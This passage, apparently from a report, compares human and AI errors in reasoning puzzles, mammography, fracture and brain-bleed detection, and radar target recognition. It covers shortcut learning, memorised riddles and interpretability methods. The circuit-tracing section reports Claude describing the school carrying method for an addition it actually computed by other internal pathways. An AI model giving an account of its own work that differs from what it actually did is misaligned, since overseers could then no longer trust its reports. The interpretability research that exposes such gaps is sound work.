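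However, the measure can show a belief bias where there is none. Half of the 160 syllogisms use nonsense words, and Poddar and colleagues count the conclusions of these syllogisms as unbelievable. A model that judged every ordinary syllogism correctly but called every nonsense one invalid would be right on all 82 problems in the first group and wrong on 38 of the 78 in the second. Its measured bias would be 49 points, higher than any in the study, even though its errors had nothing to do with belief.

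Results on the Wason task have changed too. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* compared ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with a human control group in English, Hebrew and Russian. The models were significantly more accurate than the people in every case except ChatGPT in Russian, which was the only case that showed the human error. The task is famous, so the models may have learned the solution from discussions of it.

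### Intuitive errors that appeared and disappeared

A second group of human errors appeared in language models as they grew larger and disappeared soon afterwards. The cognitive reflection test consists of arithmetic problems with a tempting wrong answer. In one version, a rice cooker and a food processor cost $200 together, and the food processor costs $40 more than the rice cooker. The rice cooker therefore costs (200 − 40) / 2 = $80. The tempting mistake is to subtract 40 from 200 and stop there, which gives $160, but then the food processor alone would cost $200.

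Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, wrote 150 questions of this kind and gave them to 455 people and ten OpenAI models:

| | Tempting wrong answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| People | 55% | 38% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 80% | 5% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 15% | 59% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 0% | 96% |

The earliest models rarely gave the tempting wrong answer because they seldom understood the question well enough to produce it. Some replied with nonsense or repeated a number from the question. A later model, GPT-3-davinci-003, gave the tempting answer more often than people did. The study compared how often models and people gave that answer, but did not compare their errors question by question.

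Changing the questions gives some evidence of how the model went wrong. In an earlier version of the study, *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, Hagendorff and Fabi (2023) removed the "more than" phrase, and GPT-3 then got every question right. If the food processor simply costs $40, subtraction gives the correct price of the rice cooker. The model had apparently been subtracting whether or not the question called for it. Psychologists explain the human error in much the same way, as solving an easier problem than the one asked. This is therefore a fairly good case of a shared error with a similar cause, though the researchers tested the altered questions only on the model, not on people.

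Writing out its working explains only part of ChatGPT's improvement. When Hagendorff and colleagues told ChatGPT-4 to answer as briefly as possible, its accuracy fell only from 95 to 88 percent, and it gave the tempting wrong answer 10 percent of the time.

In *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026), a system called Jev answered the same 150 questions, choosing the right answer from four options 99 percent of the time and the tempting wrong answer 1 percent of the time. It was also right on 96 percent of control questions, in which the tempting answer is correct, so it had not merely learned to avoid tempting answers. The comparison with people is uneven because they had to produce an answer instead of choosing one. The questions have also been public since 2023, so newer systems may have trained on them.

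*(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* gave several models a range of reasoning tasks from psychology and found that, even among these older models, most wrong answers were not the ones people typically give. GPT-3.5 made human-like errors most often, in 21.7 percent of its responses. How human a model's errors look therefore depends heavily on the choice of tasks.

### When the wording of the answer matters

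Language models first learn by predicting the next word of a text, and this can cause errors that don't come from intuition. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that models would be more accurate when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even in tasks where likelihood should not matter. One of their tests used a cipher that shifts every letter a fixed number of places through the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of messages when the answer was a likely sentence and 13 percent when it was an unlikely string of words.

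*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97 percent of the time when there were 30, but only 17 percent of the time when there were 29. The likely reason is that the number 30 appears more often in writing. A person might also miscount 29 letters as 30, but probably by counting a letter twice. The same error would then have different causes. A researcher could test this by comparing the person's accuracy on lists of 29 and 30 letters, which should be about equal.

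Some of GPT-4's errors look less human. It decoded one sentence as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" when the correct answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning". A person decoding the cipher letter by letter would probably get a few letters wrong rather than produce a fluent sentence about something else.

Training models to reason reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47 percent for the least likely answers to 92 percent for the most likely. It also tended to write more hidden reasoning before giving an unlikely answer. Both papers tested only models, and people also find familiar sentences easier, so the results don't by themselves show a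 difference between people and models.

### Puzzles with the difficulty removed

A clearer difference appears when researchers make a famous puzzle easy. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, collected 30 riddles and removed the trick from each. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because Sunday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so no trick is needed. They gave both versions to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and to 100 people, each of whom answered six:

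| | Genuine riddles | Riddles without the trick | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 84.9% | 50.7% | 67.9% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | 65.8% |

People and models had almost identical overall scores but failed on different questions. Inventing a trick accounted for 90.8 percent of the models' errors on riddles without one, while taking the riddle literally accounted for 57.6 percent of people's errors on genuine riddles.

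Memory explains much of the pattern. Given the first 40 percent of each riddle, the models could continue up to 43 percent of the riddles almost word for word. The better they had memorised a riddle, the more likely they were to solve it and the less likely to solve its altered version. People had no such advantage, because the researchers excluded their answers to riddles they already knew. Extended reasoning might have helped the models notice the change, but they answered without it.

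Reasoning models made similar errors in 2025. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) simplified 97 well-known puzzles. One starts with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. They can never all become the same colour, but proving this takes some work. The simplified version starts with 15 purple chameleons, so each can meet a yellow one, and all the chameleons end up maroon.

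OpenAI's o3 solved 87.6 percent of the original puzzles but only 74.2 percent of the easy versions, and older models dropped further. All the models Malek and colleagues tested did better when the same easy problem had a new setting, such as football fans instead of chameleons. They could do the reasoning, but the familiar wording led them to the old solution. o1 answered the easy chameleon puzzle correctly, but it reused the proof from the hard version rather than showing that the purple and yellow chameleons could simply pair off.

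Other studies found the same failure. In *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), the best of 11 models were almost perfect on 25 classic puzzles but much worse on 149 variants. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes a version of Fibonacci's puzzle about breeding rabbits in which the first pair is permanently infertile. A reasoning model reinterpreted this as "temporarily infertile" and calculated the usual growing population.

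People can also get stuck on an old method. In a 1942 experiment, Abraham Luchins had people practise a complicated way of measuring water with three jars, and many kept using it on later problems that had a much simpler solution. Models and people can therefore make the same kind of error, but different puzzles trigger it, since a model may have read thousands of copies of a riddle that a person has never heard.

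### Looking inside the model

Researchers can trace and alter a model's internal activity to find out how it produced an error. In 2025, Kim, Valentino and Freitas traced how models complete syllogisms such as "All roses are flowers, all flowers need water, therefore all roses...". The middle term, "flowers", links the premises but doesn't belong in the conclusion. According to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), models do this in three stages, during which they suppress the middle term, and parts called mover heads carry information to the answer.

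This mechanism doesn't depend on what the words mean. But other attention heads, the parts of a model that pass information between words, encode beliefs about the world and interfere with the mechanism. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) likewise describes the models' logic as entangled with their world knowledge. If this is right, a model that calls the rose argument valid looks more like it is judging by belief than like it lacks any procedure for logic.

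Researchers can test such explanations by steering, which means changing a model's internal activity while it works on a problem. *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2025) found that steering reduced content effects on syllogisms and made the models more accurate. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) adds small components that shift a model's activity on a syllogism about real things towards its activity on an abstract version.

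If steering changes the answer on the rose argument from "valid" to "invalid", the altered activity probably contributed to the error. The researcher also has to check that the model still answers "valid" for valid arguments with believable conclusions, because the steering may simply have made it answer "invalid" more often.

Some developers avoid the problem by using a separate program to check the logic. In the UFAL-CUNI system, a language model translates each sentence into formal logic, and a theorem prover then decides whether the argument is valid. The prover doesn't use the fact that roses are flowers, though that fact could still distort the model's translation. If such a system and a person both labeled the rose argument valid, we would know from the system's design that they had used different strategies, without having to trace its computation.

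A trace can also contradict the model's own account of what it did. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, describes a method that replaces parts of a model with more interpretable parts trained to imitate them, then maps how each step influences the next. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which develops Claude, used this method to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the total at around 92. Another used the 6 and the 9 to work out only the last digit, 5. Together they gave 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

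When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens. Anthropic's summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, points out that models learn their own strategies during training. Claude could therefore have learned one method for adding and learned to describe a different one from human explanations.

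The replacement parts only approximate the original model, so the map is a hypothesis. The researchers test it by altering a step in the real model and checking whether the answer changes as predicted. People can't be traced this way, because brain scans and response times are far too coarse to reveal each step of a sum. When a model and a person make the same error, a trace can therefore explain how the model made it, but explaining how the person did requires other evidence.

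Claude's answer was correct, but the same two pathways could produce a typical human mistake. Suppose a pupil and a model both say that 36 + 59 = 85. The pupil forgot to carry the 1. The model got the last digit right but estimated the sum slightly too low, at 88, so it answered 85, the nearest number that ends in 5. If asked to explain the mistake, the model might also say it forgot to carry.

A trace of the model would suggest how to test the pupil. The sum 31 + 54 involves no carrying, so a pupil whose only fault is forgetting to carry will correctly answer 85, while a model with poor estimates may still answer 75 or 95. Over a few dozen sums with carrying and a few dozen without, the pupil should make errors only in the sums with carrying, while the model should make errors in both. If the pupil also makes errors in both, forgetting to carry can't fully explain them, but the pupil still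 may not be adding the way the model does.

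## Medicine: comparing clinicians and models case by case

Medical images are useful for studying shared errors because several doctors often read the same image, and a biopsy or years of follow-up later settles what it showed. Most decisions about these images have only two possible answers, so when a doctor and a model are both wrong, they have given the same wrong answer. If both miss a tumour, it may go undetected until it has grown.

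Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, describe two models that took shortcuts on medical images. A skin cancer classifier approved for use in Europe had learned to associate surgeons' marks on the skin with melanoma, and its false positive rate rose by 40 percent in an outside test. A pneumonia classifier relied on the disease being more common at some hospitals than at others.

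### Blurred mammograms

Makino and colleagues tested whether radiologists and neural networks use the same features to find breast cancer in mammograms (breast X-rays). They blurred the mammograms and checked whose answers changed.

An image can be broken down into waves of brightness, with long waves for broad shapes and short waves for edges and specks. The researchers' filter multiplied the strength of each wave by

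M = exp(−D² / 2D₀²)

where D is the number of waves per millimetre and D₀ sets the severity. A wave at D₀ keeps 61 percent of its strength, and one twice as fine keeps 14 percent. There were eight severities, with wavelengths from 0.17 to 4 mm on the breast, plus the unaltered image.

The analysis separated microcalcifications from soft-tissue lesions. Microcalcifications are tiny specks of calcium that radiologists often have to zoom in to see. Soft-tissue lesions, such as masses, are larger, and radiologists look at a wider area of the breast to judge them.

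Ten radiologists each read the same 720 exams once, seeing one randomly chosen version of the nine for each exam. They judged whether each breast contained cancer, and 62 of the 1,440 breasts did. Five trained copies of the network GMIC, which scans the whole image and then examines suspicious patches, read all nine versions. The researchers repeated the analysis with a second network design and reached the same conclusions.

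A radiologist's answer also depends on the case and on the radiologist's own habits, so the researchers separated these influences with a statistical model:

probability of answering "malignant" = σ(b + μ + γ + ν)

The function σ turns any number into a probability. The term b is the general tendency for that kind of lesion, μ is how suspicious the case looks, and ν is how readily the reader calls such lesions malignant. The term of interest, γ, is the effect of a given severity of blur on a given kind of lesion. If b is −1, μ is 2 and ν is 0.3, the sum is 1.3 and the probability is 79 percent. A blur with a γ of −0.5 lowers the sum to 0.8 and the probability to 69 percent.

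The model also estimates how each radiologist would have answered on the versions they didn't see. From these estimates, the researchers calculated how well the answers separated cancers from other cases, using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic. For yes-or-no answers, this is the difference between the share of cancers called malignant and the share of other cases called malignant. If a reader calls 70 percent of cancers and 20 percent of other cases malignant, the statistic is 0.5.

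On soft-tissue lesions, blurring barely affected the radiologists, but it made the networks less confident and worse at separating cancers from other cases. On microcalcifications, blurring affected both groups, so the researchers could not conclude that radiologists and networks used different features. The patterns still differed somewhat. Mild blurring made only the radiologists worse at separating the cases, and severe blurring continued to harm the networks after the radiologists' performance had levelled off. If the researchers had pooled the two kinds of lesion, radiologists and networks would have looked equally sensitive to blur.

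But a network that has never seen a blurred mammogram may do badly simply because the image is unfamiliar, so Makino and colleagues trained further networks on blurred mammograms. Blurring still harmed these networks on microcalcifications, which means they needed the fine detail. On soft-tissue lesions, most of the effect disappeared. The results support the conclusion that, for soft-tissue lesions, networks trained on clear mammograms come to depend on fine detail that neither radiologists nor networks trained on blurred ones need. This is narrower than the claim that networks and radiologists use different features.

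The researchers also tested which parts of the image this detail came from. Seven radiologists marked up to three of the most suspicious regions in each image from 120 exams. The researchers then blurred only inside these regions, only outside them, or the whole image, and ran the original networks again. For microcalcifications, mild blurring inside the regions had about the same effect as blurring the whole image, so the networks relied mainly on the areas that radiologists found suspicious. For soft-tissue lesions, blurring outside the regions did about as much harm as blurring the whole image, and blurring inside them did much less.

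The networks therefore seem to use fine detail scattered across the breast when they judge soft-tissue lesions. But the area outside the marked regions is usually much larger than the area inside, so blurring it removes far more detail. Blurring an unmarked patch the same size as the marked one would have been a fairer comparison.

Makino and colleagues acknowledge several limitations. They had only 30 malignant soft-tissue lesions, so they combined masses with other types. Three of the eight levels of blurring were probably too mild for radiologists to notice, although the conclusions hold without them. Because nobody can retrain radiologists on blurred images, the researchers compared each group, radiologists and networks, only with its own results on clear images.

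The small number of lesions also weakens the finding that blurring didn't affect radiologists. With ten radiologists and nine versions, there were only about 33 readings of malignant soft-tissue lesions at each severity, too few to rule out a modest effect.

The study did not single out the cases that radiologists and networks both got wrong, but its method would work on them. If a radiologist and a network both call a harmless mass malignant, and a blur that hides only fine texture corrects the network but not the radiologist, they probably made the error for different reasons.

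### Cancers that only one side missed

Van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, looked for features that make a cancer hard for radiologists or for a commercial AI system. They started with 1,829 exams that 39 radiologists had read for earlier studies, and selected cancers on which the AI and at least one radiologist had disagreed. After exclusions, they had 15 cancers that the AI had missed and 11 that people had missed. Fourteen other radiologists then described each one:

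| | Missed by the AI | Missed by people |
|---|---|---|
| Median size | 9 mm | 21 mm |
| Described as a mass | 40.5% | 41.6% |
| Described as calcifications | 18.1% | 27.3% |
| No visible lesion | 29.0% | 15.6% |
| Very visible | 17.1% | 26.0% |
| Breast in the densest category | 10% | 32% |
| Very likely malignant | 19.5% | 32.5% |

The percentages are shares of all the descriptions, not of the cancers. The difference in size is statistically significant, but the difference in calcifications is not. The 14 radiologists also agreed little with one another, with kappas between 0.05 and 0.30 on the questions about the lesions. Of the 11 cancers that people missed, 10 came from one hospital in Padua, so some of the differences may be due to its patients or equipment.

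Van Winkel and colleagues suggest that people more often overlooked a cancer, while the AI more often detected something but scored it too low. The evidence for this is weak, because the AI's score is below the cut-off for every cancer it misses, whatever the cause. The researchers also suggest that radiologists saw some of the calcifications but thought they were benign, which would be an error of judgement rather than an oversight.

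By design, the study excludes any cancer that the AI and all the radiologists missed. It may still include cancers that the AI and some radiologists missed, because a cancer counted as missed by the AI if at least one radiologist had recognised it as suspicious.

*Comparing Radiologists' and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms* (Lewis, Wells and colleagues, 2026) included cases that were hard for both the human readers and the AI. In this pilot study, 35 readers, mostly radiologists, and a version of the AI model GMIC judged 30 mammograms with calcifications, 10 showing cancer and 20 normal or benign. The AI found 80 percent of the cancers and correctly cleared 75 percent of the other cases, while the readers averaged 63 and 68 percent. However, the researchers chose the AI's cut-off score, 0.2, because it worked best on these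 same 30 cases, which makes the AI look better than it would on new ones.

The AI was wrong on seven of the 30 cases, and most readers were wrong on six. They shared only one error, a cancer numbered case 10. That is about the overlap chance predicts, though Lewis and colleagues conclude that the AI and people found different cases difficult and might complement each other. The AI missed 2 of the 10 cancers and wrongly flagged 5 of the 20 other cases, while most readers missed 4 cancers and wrongly flagged 2 other cases. If their errors were independent, they would share 2 × 4/10 + 5 × 2/20 = 1.3 cases on average. With so few cases, the true overlap could also be considerably higher.

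Comparing the AI only with the majority of readers also hides many shared errors. In case 2, the AI gave a cancer a score of only 0.087. About 63 percent of readers identified it, so 13 of the 35 made the same error as the AI. The AI's saliency map highlighted an area that overlapped the cancer in one of the views, so the AI may have responded to the right place and still given it a low score. The 13 readers may have seen the calcifications and dismissed them, or never noticed them. Their marks could help to separate these two groups, because readers had to mark suspicious lesions and rate them from 1 to 5, where 2 meant benign.

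### Misses that a doctor and an AI share

Studies of diagnoses that both a doctor and an AI missed are rare, because someone else has to discover the miss. In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026) collected 3,902 head scans from a Stockholm emergency hospital, where two radiologists had read each scan, and later ran three AI systems on them to look for bleeding inside the skull. With this many readers, one could catch a bleed that a radiologist and an AI had both missed. The radiologists hadn't seen the AI's output and the AI didn't have their reports, so neither could copy the other's errors.

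The researchers confirmed bleeding in 176 scans. The first radiologist, usually a trainee, missed 24 of these, and the best AI system, Aidoc, missed 17. Both missed the same 7, when independent errors would have produced only about 2 (24 × 17 / 176). The kappa for these 176 scans is 0.26. All three systems did worse on the scans that the first radiologist had missed:

| AI system | Found, when the first radiologist found the bleeding | Found, when the first radiologist missed it |
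|---|---|---|
| System A | 105 of 152 (69%) | 3 of 24 (13%) |
| System B | 109 of 152 (72%) | 3 of 24 (13%) |
| Aidoc | 142 of 152 (93%) | 17 of 24 (71%) |

The true overlap may be larger, because the researchers re-examined only the scans that at least one radiologist or AI system had flagged. They treated the other 3,517 as negative, so any bleeding that all five missed would have counted as a correct answer for each of them.

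These are independent shared errors, but we can't infer their causes from the counts. The radiologist might miss a thin layer of blood along the skull because it is faint, while the AI might miss it because it resembles bone.

Some shared misses happen because the image contains nothing to find. Zeng, Houssami and colleagues (2024), in *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, review a Spanish study in which an AI sorted 15,987 breast screening exams by risk. The AI rated 13 of the 15 interval cancers as low risk, but none of the 98 cancers that radiologists had found at screening. Interval cancers come to light between two screening rounds, after radiologists have cleared the woman. The AI's misses therefore overlap with the radiologists' almost as much as they could, but some interval cancers grow after the mammogram, so neither the AI nor the radiologists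 could have seen them on it.

In *AI for interpreting screening mammograms* (Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues, 2024), experienced radiologists reviewed the earlier mammograms of 729 women with cancer to separate visible cancers from invisible ones. Two radiologists had cleared each mammogram at the time. The reviewers classified about a quarter of the cancers as missed, meaning that the earlier image showed a cancer that should have led to further tests. In the others, the signs were too slight to act on or absent.

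GMIC detected 83 percent of the missed cancers and 90 percent of those that screening had found at the first opportunity. A related network, GLAM, detected 80 and 87 percent. These results are relevant to shared errors only if the networks were given the earlier mammograms, which the two radiologists had cleared. If so, GMIC missed 17 percent of the cancers that both radiologists had missed, and GLAM missed 20 percent.

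Jiang and colleagues also had two radiologists draw a box around each cancer. The networks were less likely to detect a cancer when its two boxes matched poorly. Cancers that people find hard to locate therefore seem to be hard for these networks too. The small pilot by Lewis and colleagues could easily have missed this pattern.

### Saliency maps and radiologists' outlines

When a radiologist and an AI miss the same finding, a saliency map may not reliably show whether the AI responded to it at all. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), Saporta, Gui and colleagues compared seven saliency methods with radiologists at locating signs of ten common conditions, including fluid around the lungs. All seven methods did worse than the radiologists. Ridley's news report on the study, *Solving the 'black box'*, quotes the researchers as warning that the maps are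 not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions.

Grad-CAM fell furthest behind the radiologists on findings that were small or had complex shapes, and it located findings better when the model was more confident. Its maps are therefore likely to be least reliable for investigating missed diagnoses, because missed findings are often small and the model has usually given them low scores.

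However, a map can match the radiologists' outlines poorly and still be faithful to the model, because the model may have used something other than the disease. If the pneumonia classifier had relied on a hospital's label in the corner of the X-ray, an accurate map would highlight the label and score zero on the benchmark, which measures only whether maps locate disease.

*MedicalPatchNet*, a 2026 study, uses the same outlines to test a model that classifies chest X-rays patch by patch. The model's map comes directly from these classifications rather than from a method applied afterwards. This avoids one source of unfaithfulness, but the map still can't separate two cues within the same patch.

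Radiologists can also give the right answer while pointing to the wrong place. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (2025) compared an AI with 1,258 readers on 1,200 breasts. Readers recalled 87.5 percent of the breasts with cancer for further tests but located only 83.2 percent of the cancers. For the AI, the figures were 88.7 and 87.5 percent. Some of the difference comes from breasts with two cancers, where a reader may find only one. The rest comes from breasts recalled for the wrong reason, which would count as successes in a study that compares only answers. A reader who recalls a breast for a harmless mark and overlooks the cancer beside it misses the same cancer as an AI that clears the breast, although only the AI's answer is wrong.

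### Errors that clinicians adopt from the AI

When a doctor copies an AI's mistake, their shared error is not evidence of whether the two find the same images hard, though in the records it looks like an error each made independently.

Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues (2025), in *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, had seven radiologists look for fractures in 336 X-rays from 48 children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a genetic disease that makes bones fragile. The radiologists read all the images unaided, then read them again at least eight weeks later with the AI's marks available. The AI found 61 percent of the 206 fractures, while the average radiologist found 80 percent.

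The average radiologist changed about 72 decisions between the two rounds:

| Change in the second round | To the AI's answer | Away from the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrew a false alarm | 19.0 | 3.9 |
| Added a real fracture | 12.6 | 6.7 |
| Withdrew a real fracture | 16.3 | 8.7 |
| Added a false alarm | 1.6 | 3.1 |

Switching to the AI's answer corrected about 32 decisions per radiologist and introduced about 18 errors. In nearly all of these errors, the radiologist had correctly marked a fracture, then removed the mark after the AI missed it.

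The radiologists may have withdrawn some of the real fractures the AI missed anyway, since they also withdrew about 9 of the 126 it marked. They withdrew about 20 percent of the 80 it missed, compared with 7 percent of those it marked. The difference suggests that the AI influenced them, but the fractures it missed were probably also less clear, and people are more likely to change their minds about unclear ones. Pauling and colleagues suggest adding a control group that reads the images twice without AI, which would show how many changes come from rereading alone.

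Whether the AI helped overall depends on the measure. With it, radiologists correctly classified 92 percent of images as having a fracture or not, up from 85 percent, mostly because they raised fewer false alarms. But they found only 77 percent of individual fractures, down from 80 percent. They also agreed with one another more, and the average kappa for images rose from 0.57 to 0.78. Pauling and colleagues present this as greater consistency, but it also means that a second radiologist who has seen the same AI output is less likely to catch the first one's mistakes.

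*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) studied four radiologists acting as second readers of mammograms from 220 women. They always saw the marks of the first reader, which was either another radiologist or an AI. The second reader missed the cancer in 13 of 316 readings (4 percent) when the first reader had found it, and in 32 of 52 readings (62 percent) when the first reader had missed it.

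These 32 shared misses include cases with human first readers and cases with AI first readers, and they have at least two possible causes. Some cancers are hard for anyone to detect, and a mammogram without marks may reassure the second reader. Separating these causes would have required some of the radiologists to read the same mammograms without seeing any marks.

The second readers sometimes overruled the AI even when it was right, dismissing 13 cancers it had correctly marked but none that a human first reader had marked. With the correctness of the first reading held equal, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high after an AI reading as after a human one. Telling the second readers whether the marks came from an AI or a person raised the share of first-reader errors they corrected from 13.6 to 19.1 percent.

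The radiologists corrected 63 percent of the AI's false marks on large benign calcifications and 46 percent of those on small ones, but only 21 percent of those on benign masses. They may have found the masses suspicious even without the AI, in which case they made the same error as the AI independently. Or the box around a mass may have made it look suspicious.

### AI as a second reader

Many European screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, and hospitals are considering replacing one of them with an AI. How well this works depends largely on how much the AI's errors overlap with those of the remaining radiologist. In the Stockholm data, the first radiologist and Aidoc together would have missed 4.0 percent of the haemorrhages, compared with 1.3 percent if their errors had been independent. Even so, 4.0 percent is about the same as the second radiologist's miss rate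 of 4.5 percent.

That combined figure is a best case because Järlevi and colleagues assumed that doctors would accept every correct AI flag and dismiss every false one. The radiologists studied by Sossavi and colleagues did neither, so a hospital that adds an AI should expect a smaller gain.

Results from breast screening are nevertheless encouraging. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* (2023) simulated replacing the second radiologist with an AI on 275,900 mammograms. Cancer detection and recall rates were no worse than with two radiologists, within the margins the researchers had set, and the workload fell by 30 to 45 percent. Sossavi and colleagues also describe a Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which an AI replaced the second radiologist without reducing the number of cancers found. However, 38 percent more cases needed further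 discussion to settle a disagreement. Some extra disagreement is unavoidable when the second reader makes different errors from the first.

Radiologists should record their own reading before they see the AI's, so that the two are independent. If they later change their answer, the record will show whether they made an error themselves or adopted it from the AI.

### Investigating a missed diagnosis

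Suppose a woman learns that she has a 9 mm breast cancer, a year after a radiologist and an AI both cleared her mammogram. An investigator should first find out whether the radiologist had seen the AI's output. If the radiologist noted a suspicious mass but withdrew the note after seeing that the AI hadn't marked it, the remedy is to change when or how the AI's output appears. Retraining the radiologist to recognise small masses wouldn't help, because the radiologist did recognise this one.

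If the two readings were independent, the investigator has to find out whether the cancer was visible at the time. Reviewers who know where the cancer later appeared will find it more easily than the original radiologist could. It would be fairer to mix the old mammogram with others and give them to radiologists who don't know the outcome. If almost none of them notice anything, more training is unlikely to help, but a different type of scan might.

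A reader can miss a visible cancer by not noticing it, or by noticing it and judging it harmless. To test whether the AI responded to the mass, the investigator could digitally remove it and run the system again. If the score falls from 0.09 to 0.01, the AI had responded to the mass but too weakly, as may have happened in the pilot's case 2. If the score stays the same, the mass probably had little effect on it. As with other altered images, the editing itself may affect the score.

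Lowering the cut-off would catch some of the cancers that the AI scores too low, but it would also raise more false alarms. Zeng and colleagues combined results for one AI system that scores mammograms up to 10. With a cut-off of 9, the system missed cancers in 0.12 percent of all exams and raised false alarms in 11 percent. Lowering the cut-off to 3 reduced missed cancers to 0.02 percent but increased false alarms to 72 percent.

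If the AI had instead relied on fine texture elsewhere in the breast, a lower cut-off would not fix that. Training on blurred mammograms, as Makino and colleagues did, might make the AI less dependent on such texture, but it would not help a radiologist who had overlooked the mass while searching. An AI that marks suspicious areas might help that radiologist, though this one would not until someone had corrected its own error. If the AI and the radiologist had misjudged the same faint calcifications, a magnified image could help both by showing the shape and number of the specks more clearly.

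## Defence: target recognition studies and accident inquiries

Armed forces use computers to tell military vehicles from civilian ones, or hostile missiles from friendly aircraft, a task called automatic target recognition. An error can kill people within minutes, so the usual safeguard is to have a person check the computer's answer before anyone fires.

A human check protects only against errors the person doesn't share. Suppose a system mistakes 50 civilian lorries for missile launchers. An analyst who studies the images might recognise 45 of them as lorries. But if the system was misled by long pipes on the lorries, the pipes may mislead the analyst too, who might then recognise perhaps only 10. An analyst who sees only a symbol for "launcher", and no image, may not correct any of the errors.

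### Radar images and their backgrounds

Synthetic aperture radar makes images of the ground from radar echoes, so it works at night and in bad weather. A vehicle appears as a cluster of bright points with a dark shadow behind it, where the radar beam couldn't reach. Engineers call the speckled echoes from the surrounding ground "clutter".

For more than 25 years, researchers have tested classifiers on MSTAR, a public collection of radar images of ten types of military vehicle. Networks now get about 99 percent of the standard test right, but part of that success comes from the clutter, the radar background around the vehicle. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) traces this discovery to 2004 and 2005, when Schumacher and others found that several recognition methods exploited clutter shared by the training and test images. In 2018, Heiligers and Huizing applied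 Grad-CAM to a network with 97.6 percent accuracy and found that it relied on clutter for six of the ten types. When Belloni and others removed the clutter from a trained classifier's test images, its accuracy fell from 98 to 33 percent. Masking the vehicle instead reduced it to 27 percent.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, measured how much each part of an image contributed to a network's score for the correct vehicle type. They divided the MSTAR images into vehicle, shadow and clutter, replaced some parts with random noise, and recorded the score. A part's contribution depends on which other parts are already visible, so they used the Shapley value, which averages the contribution over every order in which the parts could appear.

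For example, leave out the shadow and suppose that the score is 0 with only noise, 6 with the vehicle, 3 with the clutter and 10 with both. The vehicle adds 6 if it appears first and 7 if it appears second, an average of 6.5. The clutter adds 3 or 4, an average of 3.5. Their shares are therefore 65 and 35 percent. These are the real shares for four of the eight networks in the study:

| Network | Vehicle | Clutter | Shadow | Test accuracy |
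|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM-CNN | 53.2% | 27.1% | 19.7% | 97.2% |
| A-ConvNet | 44.5% | 35.9% | 19.6% | 95.7% |
| ResNet50 | 36.5% | 37.8% | 25.7% | 98.0% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 27.4% | 49.7% | 23.0% | 98.2% |

ConvNeXt-Tiny was the most accurate of the eight models and also had the largest share for clutter, so test accuracy did not reveal the problem.

All the MSTAR vehicles stood on flat grassland, but the height and wetness of the vegetation can change the radar return. Li and colleagues found that the ratio of the vehicle's brightness to the ground's differed between vehicle types but was similar in training and test images. When they randomised this ratio, the ground clutter contributed a smaller share of the networks' score for the correct type, though large networks still used the clutter's texture. Because they measured contributions to the correct type's score, their results don't explain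 the networks' errors.

Shaya repeated the background test on newer data. ATRNet-STAR contains 40 types of civilian vehicle in five scenes, and one of its official tests uses scenes that were absent from training. Shaya trained separate networks on whole images, on images with a square around the vehicle blacked out, and on images with everything outside such a square blacked out:

| What the network saw | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, same scenes | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
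|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 99.1% | 90.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 73.3% | 63.3% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 98.5% | 87.3% | 30.8% |
| Guessing | 10.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

Shaya trained a new network for each kind of image, so the 73.3 percent shows how much information the background holds, not how much of it an ordinary network uses. The results on new scenes are better evidence of that. Networks trained without the background did 8 points better there than networks trained with it, so the second group had apparently learned something misleading from the background. The "vehicle only" images also included some ground, because for a vehicle of median size, about two thirds of the visible square lies outside the box that marks the vehicle.

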